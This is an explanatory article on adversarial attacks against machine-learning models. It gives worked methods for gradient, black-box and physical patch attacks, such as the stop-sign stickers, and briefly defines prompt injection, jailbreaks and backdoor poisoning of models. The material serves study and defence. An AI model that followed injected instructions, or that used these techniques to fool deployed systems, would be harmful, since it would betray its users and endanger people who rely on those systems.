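# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning models: methods, practical harms and simulation with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

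## What an adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a machine-learning system to make it err, leak information or reveal enough for the attacker to build a working copy. The attacker may tamper with the system's inputs or training data, or may only send it carefully chosen queries. The study of these attacks and of defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

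In the best-known adversarial attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*) put a few black and white stickers on a real stop sign. To a passer-by, it looked like a stop sign with some graffiti. A neural network trained to classify American road signs labelled it Speed Limit 45 in every photograph from the stationary tests and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a video taken in a moving car. Without the stickers, the network classified the sign correctly every time.

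The photograph of the stickered sign is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. If a classifier f correctly labels an image x as y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Writers disagree about whether the change has to be invisible. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the change as small and stresses that the original and altered pictures can look identical to the human eye. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues. Its glossary has a looser definition, which covers any modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave.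 The looser definition is more useful for driving, because a camera may not register a change too faint for people to see, and the stickers were in plain view.

Any claim about an attack also needs a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits. In the stop sign attack, the goal was to make the classifier read the sign as Speed Limit 45. The attackers knew the network's design and all its internal numbers. They could alter the face of the sign but nothing inside the car, and they could use only printable colours and shapes that would pass for vandalism. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves and cropped each picture to the sign by hand, and the test did not involve a vehicle deciding whether to brake.

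### The machine learning involved

A computer stores a grey image as a list of numbers, one brightness value per pixel (a colour image needs three per pixel). A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a score for each label in a fixed set, such as "stop" or "yield". Its answer is the label with the highest score. An object detector takes an image of a whole street scene, draws boxes around the things in it and labels each box. Vassilev and colleagues say that detectors are harder to attack because the attack has to work across many boxes of different sizes at once.

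A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, often millions of numbers, which are set during training. A training algorithm runs labelled examples through the model and computes a loss, a single number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process. To choose the direction of each adjustment, it uses the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. After training, the developers usually freeze the parameters and use the model on new inputs.

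An attacker can use the gradient calculation from training to change the image instead of the model. With the parameters held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows which pixels to brighten or darken to increase the loss. A large share of the attacks on image models start from this calculation.

### The families of attack

The NIST taxonomy first sorts attacks by whether they target predictive or generative AI. Predictive AI assigns labels or estimates quantities, as a spam filter or a sign classifier does. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. Within each type, Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the stage it targets (training or deployment) and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control.

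Attacks can be classified by the attacker's goal, and three of the categories come from ordinary computer security. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely, reliable service, for instance through inputs crafted to make the model waste time and electricity. An integrity violation makes the system perform wrongly in the way the attacker intends. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information. A fourth category, misuse enablement, applies to generative systems and means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's output.

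The stop sign is an example of an evasion attack, which alters the input to a trained model. Poisoning attacks alter the training data or the training process. They can degrade the model's overall performance, change its output only for a few inputs that the attacker cares about, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. BadNets, the 2017 work that introduced backdoors, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the chosen class. A backdoor attack usually requires someone to plant the association during training and then show the model the trigger.

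Two families of attack work by querying a trained model. An extraction attack copies the model's function or parameters. An inference attack reveals something about the training data, such as whether it included a particular patient's record or what share of the records had some sensitive trait. (Engineers also use "inference" to mean the ordinary running of a model.) NIST classifies both as privacy attacks, even though stealing a sign classifier exposes nobody's personal details. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the field now commonly says "privacy" where traditional security would say "confidentiality".

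Prompt injection is a newer type of attack in which someone places instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of instructions from its user or developer. It works because the model receives both instructions and data as text through the same channel. NIST calls this a direct prompting attack when the attacker types the prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack meant to defeat restrictions on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the model will later process for someone else.

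IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (ART), an open-source Python library for simulating attacks and testing defences, uses a shorter list of four threats: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. These fit fairly easily into the NIST scheme.

| Family | Stage attacked | Goal under NIST | ART category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Integrity | Evasion |
| Poisoning, with backdoors | Training | Availability or integrity; for generative systems also privacy or misuse | Poisoning |
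| Extraction | Use | Privacy (of the model) | Extraction |
| Inference | Use | Privacy (of the training data) | Inference |
| Prompt injection | Use | Any of the four | None of its own |

Other lists are even shorter. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022), which used ART to attack simulated cars, covers evasion, poisoning and extraction but not inference. The categories of predictive and generative AI also overlap. Poisoning and extraction apply to both, and people use generative models for predictive tasks such as sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable.

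### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and so can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a confidence score for each label or just the winning label, which gives the attacker less information. Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They also describe an intermediate gray-box attack, in which the attacker might know a model's design but not its parameters.

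A vandal who prints out an attack probably wouldn't have white-box access to the model. Researchers assume this access because it tests the worst case, and a defence that stops an attacker with full knowledge of the model should also stop one who knows less. Eykholt and colleagues add that an attacker could first extract an approximate copy of a car's model and then use the copy to design the attack. That is plausible, but they didn't try it, and they leave black-box use of their method as an open question.

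An untargeted attack succeeds if the model's output is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong output, written f(x + δ) = y* for a chosen label y*. The distinction may matter less than it seems for a stop sign, because a car that reads the sign as "yield" could fail to stop even if the attacker's target was "Speed Limit 45".

### Measuring the change and the success

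Without a limit on the perturbation the whole exercise is trivial, because an attacker could swap the stop sign for a picture of a speed limit sign. The limit is the perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), and it means something only together with a norm, which is a rule for turning a list of changes into one number. Three norms are common:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed.
- L2 squares each change, adds up the squares and takes the square root, which gives the straight-line distance between the two images.
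- L-infinity (L∞) takes the largest change to any single pixel.

A four-pixel image has brightness values (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9), where 0 is black and 1 is white. We change it in three ways.

| Perturbation | Altered image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.9) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0, 0, −0.4) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

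The last row is the smallest change by L2 and L∞ and the largest by L0. An L∞ budget of ε = 0.1 allows only that row, while an L0 budget of one pixel allows only the top one. Image size also affects L2. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 of 0.2 here, but 2.8 on an image of 784 pixels, the size of a standard handwritten-digit picture. So two papers that both report "ε = 0.5" may be describing quite different attacks.

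Norms also match human perception only loosely, and they are nearly useless for some inputs, such as text, which has no brightness to change slightly. One attack on chatbots spelled out a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this didn't change the meaning of the request.

The usual measure of how well an attack works is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Eykholt and colleagues count only those pictures whose unaltered version the classifier got right:

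attack success rate = (clean version correct and altered version labelled y*) ÷ (clean version correct)

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and the attack makes it label 72 of those 90 as the target class. The attack's success rate is 72/90, or 80%. The calculation excludes the other 10 images because the classifier got them wrong without the attack.

An attack's measured success rate depends on its goal. The same researchers put a sticker on a coffee mug to make a classifier label it "cash machine", and it did so in 71.4% of the pictures. Scored as an untargeted attack, the sticker worked in 100% of them, since the classifier never chose the label "mug". The rate also depends on what is counted. The 84.8% for the stop sign is a share of video frames, and a car that took a majority vote over many frames could misread the sign on nearly every approach or on fewer,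 depending on how the errors were distributed.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, but email made the problem practical. Many early spam filters were linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word in a message and block the message if the total is too high. A spammer could lower the total by padding an advertisement with words common in legitimate mail. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and separately Lowd and Meek, showed that such filters had adversarial examples. In 2006 researchers used poisoning against software that generates signatures for computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues added messages full of ordinary words, marked as spam, to a spam filter's training data, which made the filter block legitimate mail.

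Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and seriously weakened the hope that more complicated models would hold up better. For a given image and a given wrong label, they searched for the smallest change in L2 that would produce that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They report finding a hard-to-see change for every sample on every network they studied. On AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the distortion averaged about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Biggio and colleagues independently arrived at a similar gradient-based method the same year.

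In the paper's comparison with random noise, noise strong enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. A network can withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a tiny change in the right direction, so tests with random noise reveal little about how safe it is from an attacker.

Szegedy and colleagues also found that examples made for one network often fooled another, a property now called transfer. An attacker without access to a model can therefore build a substitute, make examples that fool it, and use them against the original. In the 2013 results, though, transfer varied widely. Examples made for one linear classifier raised the error of a near-identical one to 87.1%. Examples made for a small neural network produced an error of 21.1% on another linear classifier, which already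 misclassified 21.2% of its unaltered training images, so these examples did not transfer.

### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Researchers have published a great many papers since then; Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 posted between 2021 and July 2024. Much of this work is about whether an attack is possible, which mathematics and laboratory experiments can settle for a stated model, budget and level of access.

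An attack that changes a model's output may not change what the whole system does. A car also has brakes, other sensors and perhaps a map, and it will process many more frames. Evidence of an effect on the whole system has to come from physical tests or from closed-loop simulation, in which the model's outputs drive the vehicle and so change its next inputs. Effects on the model and on the system are easy to confuse. The introduction to the NIST taxonomy lists vehicles swerving into oncoming lanes, which is a change in the car's behavior, alongside stop signs misclassified as speed limits, which is only a change in the model's output.

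Finding out whether anyone has used an adversarial attack to cause harm takes incident records, court cases and surveys of the organisations that run machine-learning systems, because a success rate only measures how often an attack works when someone tries it. Vassilev and colleagues make this distinction for malware detection, noting that researchers had evaded several commercial security products but that those demonstrations did not result in attacks in the wild.

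## How an attacker computes a misleading input

### A linear model, worked in full

A model that only multiplies and adds is enough to show how faint changes can reverse a decision. Suppose such a model decides whether a picture of 1,000 pixels shows a stop sign. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel (from 0 to 1) by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b to get a score:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b

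Every weight here is either 0.05 or −0.05. The model converts the score s to a probability with the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and labels the image "stop sign" when the score is above 0, meaning the probability is above one half. One photograph has a score of 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73.

The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.03, just under eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015, but the 1,000 changes add up to a drop of 1.5. The new score is −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38, so the model now classifies the image as "not a stop sign".

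If the attacker instead tosses a coin to choose the direction of each pixel's change, about half the changes lower the score and half raise it. They mostly cancel, so the score typically moves by only 0.0015 × √1000, or about 0.05, and stays close to 1.0. Matching the deliberate attack by luck would take a result more than thirty standard deviations from the average.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general form of this argument. With n inputs, an average weight of size m and a budget of ε per input, the attacker can move the score by ε × m × n, while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε. The argument assumes that weights don't shrink as inputs are added. But the advantage over coin tosses doesn't depend on the size of the weights. If they are all equal, the advantage is √n, so it grows with the size of the picture even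 if the weights shrink.

### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single list of weights connecting pixels to the answer. It does have a gradient, which plays the same role near a given picture. If J(x, y) is the loss for picture x with correct label y, and g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels, then for a small change η

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + η₁g₁ + η₂g₂ + … + ηₙgₙ

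The attacker wants the largest loss, and may move each pixel by at most ε. The sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

In the linear example, the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), and its gradient for pixel i is −0.27wᵢ. The gradient's sign is opposite to the weight's, so FGSM produces the same change made by hand above and raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.97. No other change within the budget raises a linear model's loss more, but for a neural network the formula is only an approximation.

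FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, not its size. A pixel that barely affects the loss therefore moves as far as the most important one. This is allowed because an L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label moves the input against the gradient of the loss for that label, instead of along the gradient of the loss for the correct one.

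Goodfellow and colleagues altered images with ε = 0.25 and raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, which is a big change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them.

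The weakness of taking a single step is clearer on larger photographs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives FGSM error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps out of 255. Raising the budget sixteenfold barely changed the error rate. The gradient describes the loss only near the original picture, and a long step can go well beyond the region where that description is accurate.

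### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

The obvious remedy is to take a short step, recompute the gradient and step again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip{ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)) }

1. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
2. Move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient.
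3. Clip any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid brightness range.
4. Repeat.

Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel's brightness by one step per round and set the number of rounds to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A budget of ε = 16 therefore takes 20 gradient calculations, compared with one for FGSM.

The extra steps make no difference on the linear model, because the gradient's signs never change and three steps of 0.01 end exactly where one step of 0.03 does. They do help on a network. Across 50,000 ImageNet pictures, FGSM halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 classifier at the smallest budgets, then lowered it little further until ε passed 32, when the noise was also starting to make the pictures hard for people to recognize. BIM fooled the classifier more often than FGSM at every budget below 48, with much finer changes.

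ImageNet has many near-duplicate labels, so an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. To cause a more serious mistake, Kurakin and colleagues also stepped towards whichever label the network considered least likely, such as "airplane" for a dog. They present this as a separate method, but *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the paper describing ART, attributes the least-likely target to the original BIM, although the library doesn't use it by default. Results labelled "BIM" may therefore come from either attack, so it helps to check which one the experimenters ran before comparing them.

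Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where θ stands for the model's parameters and S is the set of permitted perturbations. The update is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves a picture to the nearest permitted one. Under an L∞ budget, projection is the same as BIM's clipping. PGD adds a random starting point inside the budget and usually several restarts, from which the attacker keeps the most damaging result. ART runs BIM as PGD with the random start switched off.

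A search that always moves towards higher loss may stop at a local maximum, even if the loss is much higher elsewhere. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual pictures of digits and small objects. The searches ended far apart but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated points of much higher loss could exist. The conjecture rests on two collections of small images, but researchers have largely acted as if it were true. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. The amount of computation depends on how many steps and starting points the attacker uses. For example, 40 steps from each of 10 starting points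 require 400 gradient calculations per picture.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM, BIM and PGD limit the size of the change to the input and try to maximise the model's error within that limit. An attacker can instead look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer.

For the linear model this has an exact solution. The shortest route, in L2 distance, to the boundary where the score is zero runs straight along the weights:

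r = −(s / ‖w‖²) · w

The squared length of the weights is 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5, so each pixel moves by (1.0/2.5) × 0.05 = 0.02. The original attack used 0.03, which is 50% more than needed.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply this formula repeatedly to a network. At the current picture they compute the gradient of each label's score and pretend that the scores change linearly. They then work out how far away the boundary with each wrong label is:

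distance to label k = |fₖ − f_original| / ‖∇fₖ − ∇f_original‖₂

The attacker moves the picture to the nearest boundary, estimated as if the network were linear, and checks the label. Because the network is not linear, the label may not have changed, in which case the attacker repeats the calculation from the new picture. At the end, the attacker enlarges the total change by 2% to push the picture across the boundary.

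On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool changed a picture by an average of 0.19% of its L2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM, but took 800 milliseconds instead of 80. Measuring by L2 puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because it moves every pixel by the full amount by design. The search that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 is a fairer comparison because, like DeepFool, it minimises L2. On a small digit classifier, its changes were 25% of the picture's length, against 20% for DeepFool, and it took more than 4 seconds instead of 110 milliseconds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claim only that DeepFool gets close to the smallest change in practice, not that it always finds it. DeepFool also doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong label the classifier gives.

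The attack by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, is slower and does aim at a chosen label t. Its L2 version minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),  where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i before it converts scores to probabilities. With κ set to 0, f measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. The constant c sets how much missing the target label counts relative to changing the picture.

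The linear model shows why c matters if its score is read as the lead of "stop sign" over the target. With c = 0.4, the optimum is to move each pixel by 0.01, which only lowers the score to 0.5, so the attack fails. With c = 0.8 or more, the optimum is 0.02 per pixel and the score reaches zero, as with DeepFool. A very large c has the same optimum here, but on a real network it pushes the search too quickly towards misclassification, and the resulting change is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore looks for the smallest c that works. Setting κ to 0.5 would require the target to lead by 0.5, which takes a change of 0.03 per pixel.

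Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each altered pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies in that range, so the optimiser can use any value of v. They then round the pixels to whole brightness steps. Rounding can stop such a small change from misleading the model, in which case they repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

In their comparison of different versions of f, they tried 20 values of c for each picture and ran 10,000 steps of optimisation for each value, or 200,000 steps in all. After only 1,000 steps, the optimiser was within 5% of its final result 92% of the time. The attack finds very small changes. In one extreme case, they changed Inception v3's answer by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The attack also succeeded on every image against a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks to 0.5%.

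| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Main cost per picture |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Highest loss within an L∞ budget, by one step | 1 gradient |
| BIM | Highest loss within an L∞ budget, by many steps | About 20 gradients at a budget of 16/255 |
| PGD | Highest loss within a budget, from random starts | Steps × restarts |
| DeepFool | Smallest L2 change to any wrong label | Gradients for all candidate labels at each step |
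| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Smallest L2 change to a chosen label | Up to 200,000 gradient steps |

### Attacks without access to the gradient

An attacker who can't see inside the model can run PGD on a substitute trained on the target's outputs, and rely on the resulting examples to transfer to the target. This can work well between similar models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve digit classifiers from different random starting points and pooled their outputs. Examples designed to fool just one of the twelve produced an error rate of 87.9% in the pool. But the twelve shared a design and a training set, which an attacker's substitute and its target may not. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) point out in *HopSkipJumpAttack* that transfer often needs a carefully designed substitute, or even part of the original training data. Carlini and Wagner made transfer more likely by raising κ, which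 pushed the examples well past the substitute's boundary.

If the target returns a confidence for each label, the attacker doesn't need a substitute. The simple black-box attack (SimBA) of Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, works by trial and error:

1. Choose at random a pixel not tried before.
2. Brighten it by a fixed step and query the model. Keep the change if the confidence in the correct label falls.
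3. Otherwise, darken it by the same step and query again. Keep that change if the confidence falls, and discard the pixel if it doesn't.
4. Stop when the label changes.

With a step of 0.2 on the linear model, each pixel lowers the score by 0.01, so the attacker needs to change about 100 pixels. Half of the first guesses are right and the rest need a second query, so the attack averages 1.5 queries per pixel, or 150 in total. Because every step changes a different pixel, the total L2 size after T successful steps is 0.2 × √T, or 2.0 here. That is about three times the shortest possible change, 0.63, which the attacker can't compute without access to the model's internals.

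Against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, Guo and colleagues' SimBA attack succeeded on 98.6% of pictures with an average of 1,665 queries. Half the pictures took fewer than about 950. A variant that adds smooth, wave-like patterns instead of changing single pixels lowered the average to 1,283 but failed slightly more often. They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels pictures, trying to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. They succeeded on 70% of the images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 at the time. In one case, the service labelled a picture of camera equipment as a gun. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) still treats SimBA as a strong black-box baseline.

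SimBA doesn't work against a service that returns only the winning label, because most small changes leave the label as it was. HopSkipJump, an attack by Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem by working at the boundary between two labels, where a tiny change can switch the label. It starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong, such as the original with heavy noise added. A binary search between this picture and the original finds a point on the boundary. The attacker then repeats three operations.

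The first is to estimate the gradient's direction from labels alone. The attacker adds many small random nudges u₁, …, u_B to the boundary picture, queries the model on each, and computes

(1/B) · Σ φ(x + ηu_b) · u_b

where φ is +1 if the nudged picture fools the model and −1 if it doesn't, and η is the size of the nudge. Nudges in helpful directions count positively and the others count in reverse, so the average points roughly away from the correct label. Next the attacker takes a step in that direction, shortening it until the result still fools the model. Another binary search then returns to the boundary, at a point closer to the original. After enough rounds the picture looks almost like the original and still gets the wrong label.

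Attacks that rely on labels alone need a great many queries. One of them, the older Boundary Attack, averaged 123,407 queries per picture in the comparison by Guo and colleagues. At the limit of 1,800 requests a minute that Chen and colleagues report for Google's service, that would take over an hour for one picture. The attack might also be detected, since a service can monitor for large numbers of nearly identical images. HopSkipJump wastes fewer queries because it uses information from failed nudges, which the Boundary Attack discards. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that HopSkipJump beat the Boundary Attack on both success rate and size of change. An attacker can't feed thousands of near-identical frames to a passing car, so for driving, these methods are realistic mainly for someone who has bought the same camera system and can test it on a bench.

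*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) sets the tightest possible L0 limit, letting the attacker change only one pixel, but by any amount. The attack uses differential evolution, which starts with a set of candidate changes, each a position and a colour, combines them to produce new ones and keeps those that do better. It needs the model's confidence scores but no gradient. The attack changed the label of 68.36% of test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures 32 pixels square. On the much larger ImageNet pictures it worked for 16.04%, with an average confidence of only 22.91% in the new label. It would be impossible against the linear model with equal weights, where one pixel could never move the score by more than 0.05. A network fooled by this attack must therefore depend far more on some pixels than on others.

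### Object detectors and printable patches

Before an object detector settles on its final boxes, it considers a large number of candidates, many of them overlapping, and assigns each a position, a confidence that it contains an object and a score for each label. It then drops low-confidence boxes and merges duplicates. Its training loss adds up the errors of all these outputs:

L = a · L_box + b · L_object + c · L_label

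An attacker can run FGSM or PGD on this total without changing the method, but raising the total doesn't control which error the detector makes. The attack might shift the box around a stop sign by a few pixels, or produce a phantom pedestrian in the sky, while the detector still reports the sign. An attacker who wants a specific error therefore chooses the terms that produce it. To hide the sign, the attacker lowers the confidence of every candidate box that overlaps it, because a single remaining box is enough for the detector to report the sign. To relabel the sign, the attacker leaves the confidence alone and raises the score of the wrong label in those same boxes. To create a false object, the attacker raises the confidence of boxes over an empty part of the scene.

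On a real road the attacker also has no control over the pixels. A printed patch has to work from different distances and angles, in sun and shade, and through whatever blur the camera adds. Attackers handle this by optimising the average result over many simulated views, an approach that researchers call expectation over transformation. If A is the detector's confidence score for the sign, the attacker looks for the patch p that minimises

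average over scenes x and views t of A( x with p pasted in as seen in view t )

1. Start with a patch of random colours.
2. Draw a batch of street scenes and, for each, a random size, rotation, viewing angle, brightness and blur.
3. Paste the patch into each scene accordingly and run the detector.
4. Follow the gradient back through the detector and the pasting operation to the patch, and average it over the batch.
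5. Adjust the patch, keep its colours within the printable range, and repeat with a new batch.

In a patch attack, the patch's area limits the attacker, usually without a small ε on how much each pixel can change. The attacker can change the pixels in the patch as much as the printer allows.

Averaging scores over several views can favor a patch that works in fewer of them. Suppose the detector misses a sign when its score is below 0, and the attacker is comparing two patches over three views. Patch A gives scores of −2, 0.5 and 0.5, and patch B gives −0.2 in all three. Patch A has the lower average (−0.33 against −0.2), although it hides the sign in only one view. The attacker can avoid this by counting any score below a chosen floor as equal to the floor, as κ does in the Carlini-Wagner attack. With a floor of −0.2, patch A's average rises to 0.27, so patch B has the lower average.

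Eykholt and colleagues optimised their stop sign stickers in broadly this way, with a mask to confine them to parts of the sign and a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. A patch optimised for views from 5 to 20 metres may not work at 50 metres, where a fast car may need to begin braking.

Some attacks still work through a camera without any of this effort. Kurakin and colleagues printed ordinary adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, and the classifier still misclassified a large fraction of the photos. But they held the phone roughly square to the page in normal indoor light, and gave the classifier neatly cropped pictures.

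### Why such inputs exist

An attacker can use any of these methods without knowing why the model is so easy to fool. Researchers have debated the reason since 2013, and the answer would help show whether better training could remove the problem or whether it is inherent in how networks represent information.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to linearity. They argue that networks share the weakness of the linear model with 1,000 inputs because designers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Researchers had earlier suspected the reverse, that networks are so irregular that tiny pockets of error are scattered everywhere. In that case, different models would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, one linear and one strongly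 non-linear. When the deep network and the linear model both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the non-linear model, the figure was 54.3%. The result fits the linear explanation, though even 54.3% is far more than chance would produce among nine wrong digits.

Carlini and Wagner found something similar with a different method. As they gradually blended an original picture into its adversarial version, the target label's raw score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted.

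*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly and found evidence against it. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow one linear formula in one region of possible pictures and another formula in the next. The paper counted the regions along the line from a picture to its FGSM version. The linear account predicts that both ends lie in the same region, but they lay in different ones, and the line crossed more regions than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the account's basic assumption. The result certainly rules out the strict version. But a network can switch formulas hundreds of times along a line and still be nearly linear if each change is small, and the count doesn't measure the size of the changes. The result is therefore compatible with the near-straight lines of Carlini and Wagner.

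*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) instead attributes adversarial examples to the data. It argues that pictures contain patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice and a small perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy can be expected to use these patterns. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures of dogs, for example, so that a network classified them as cats, and labelled them "cat". They did the same for other classes, then trained a new network only on these pictures, which looked mislabelled to people. The new network did far better than chance on unaltered test pictures. It had never been trained on a picture labelled "cat" that a person would recognise as a cat, so the perturbations must have carried real information about cats. This is strong evidence that such patterns exist, but it doesn't show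 that every adversarial perturbation consists of them.

The newest candidate is superposition, an idea from research into the internal workings of networks. A network may need to represent more features (fur, wheels, red octagons) than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles, so changing one feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. If 100 minor features each overlap with "stop sign" by 0.1, changing each by 0.1 shifts the "stop sign" reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.0, even without a direct change to the "stop sign" feature. The shift would be zero if the directions were all at right angles. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear model, applied to features inside the network.

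Arora et al. (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, cite earlier work showing that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in toy models, which are small artificial networks built to show the effect. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and that training them for robustness changed the superposition. They suggest that superposition may be a major contributor to adversarial examples, or even the primary cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) uses toy models and public datasets to connect well-established gradient attacks with interference between features.

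The evidence is weaker for realistic networks. Gorton and Lewis intervened in only one direction in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, showing that adversarial training (training on attacked pictures) altered superposition. Adversarial training also changes many other things, so the altered superposition could be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause. Arora et al. raise a related concern that one analysis of deep networks correlates attack patterns with interference in the final layer but doesn't recover the intermediate features that the theory is about. A more telling experiment would reduce superposition in a full-sized network, leave its training otherwise unchanged, and test whether PGD then needs a larger budget.

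## How the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox works

### Origins and scope

IBM Research's laboratory in Ireland started ART and released the first version in April 2018. That version worked only with neural networks built in the programming libraries TensorFlow and Keras, and IBM aimed it mainly at image recognition. Similar collections of attacks already existed, but Nicolae and Sinn (2018) wrote in *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* that theirs differed mainly in its focus on defences, which developers could combine to protect a real system.

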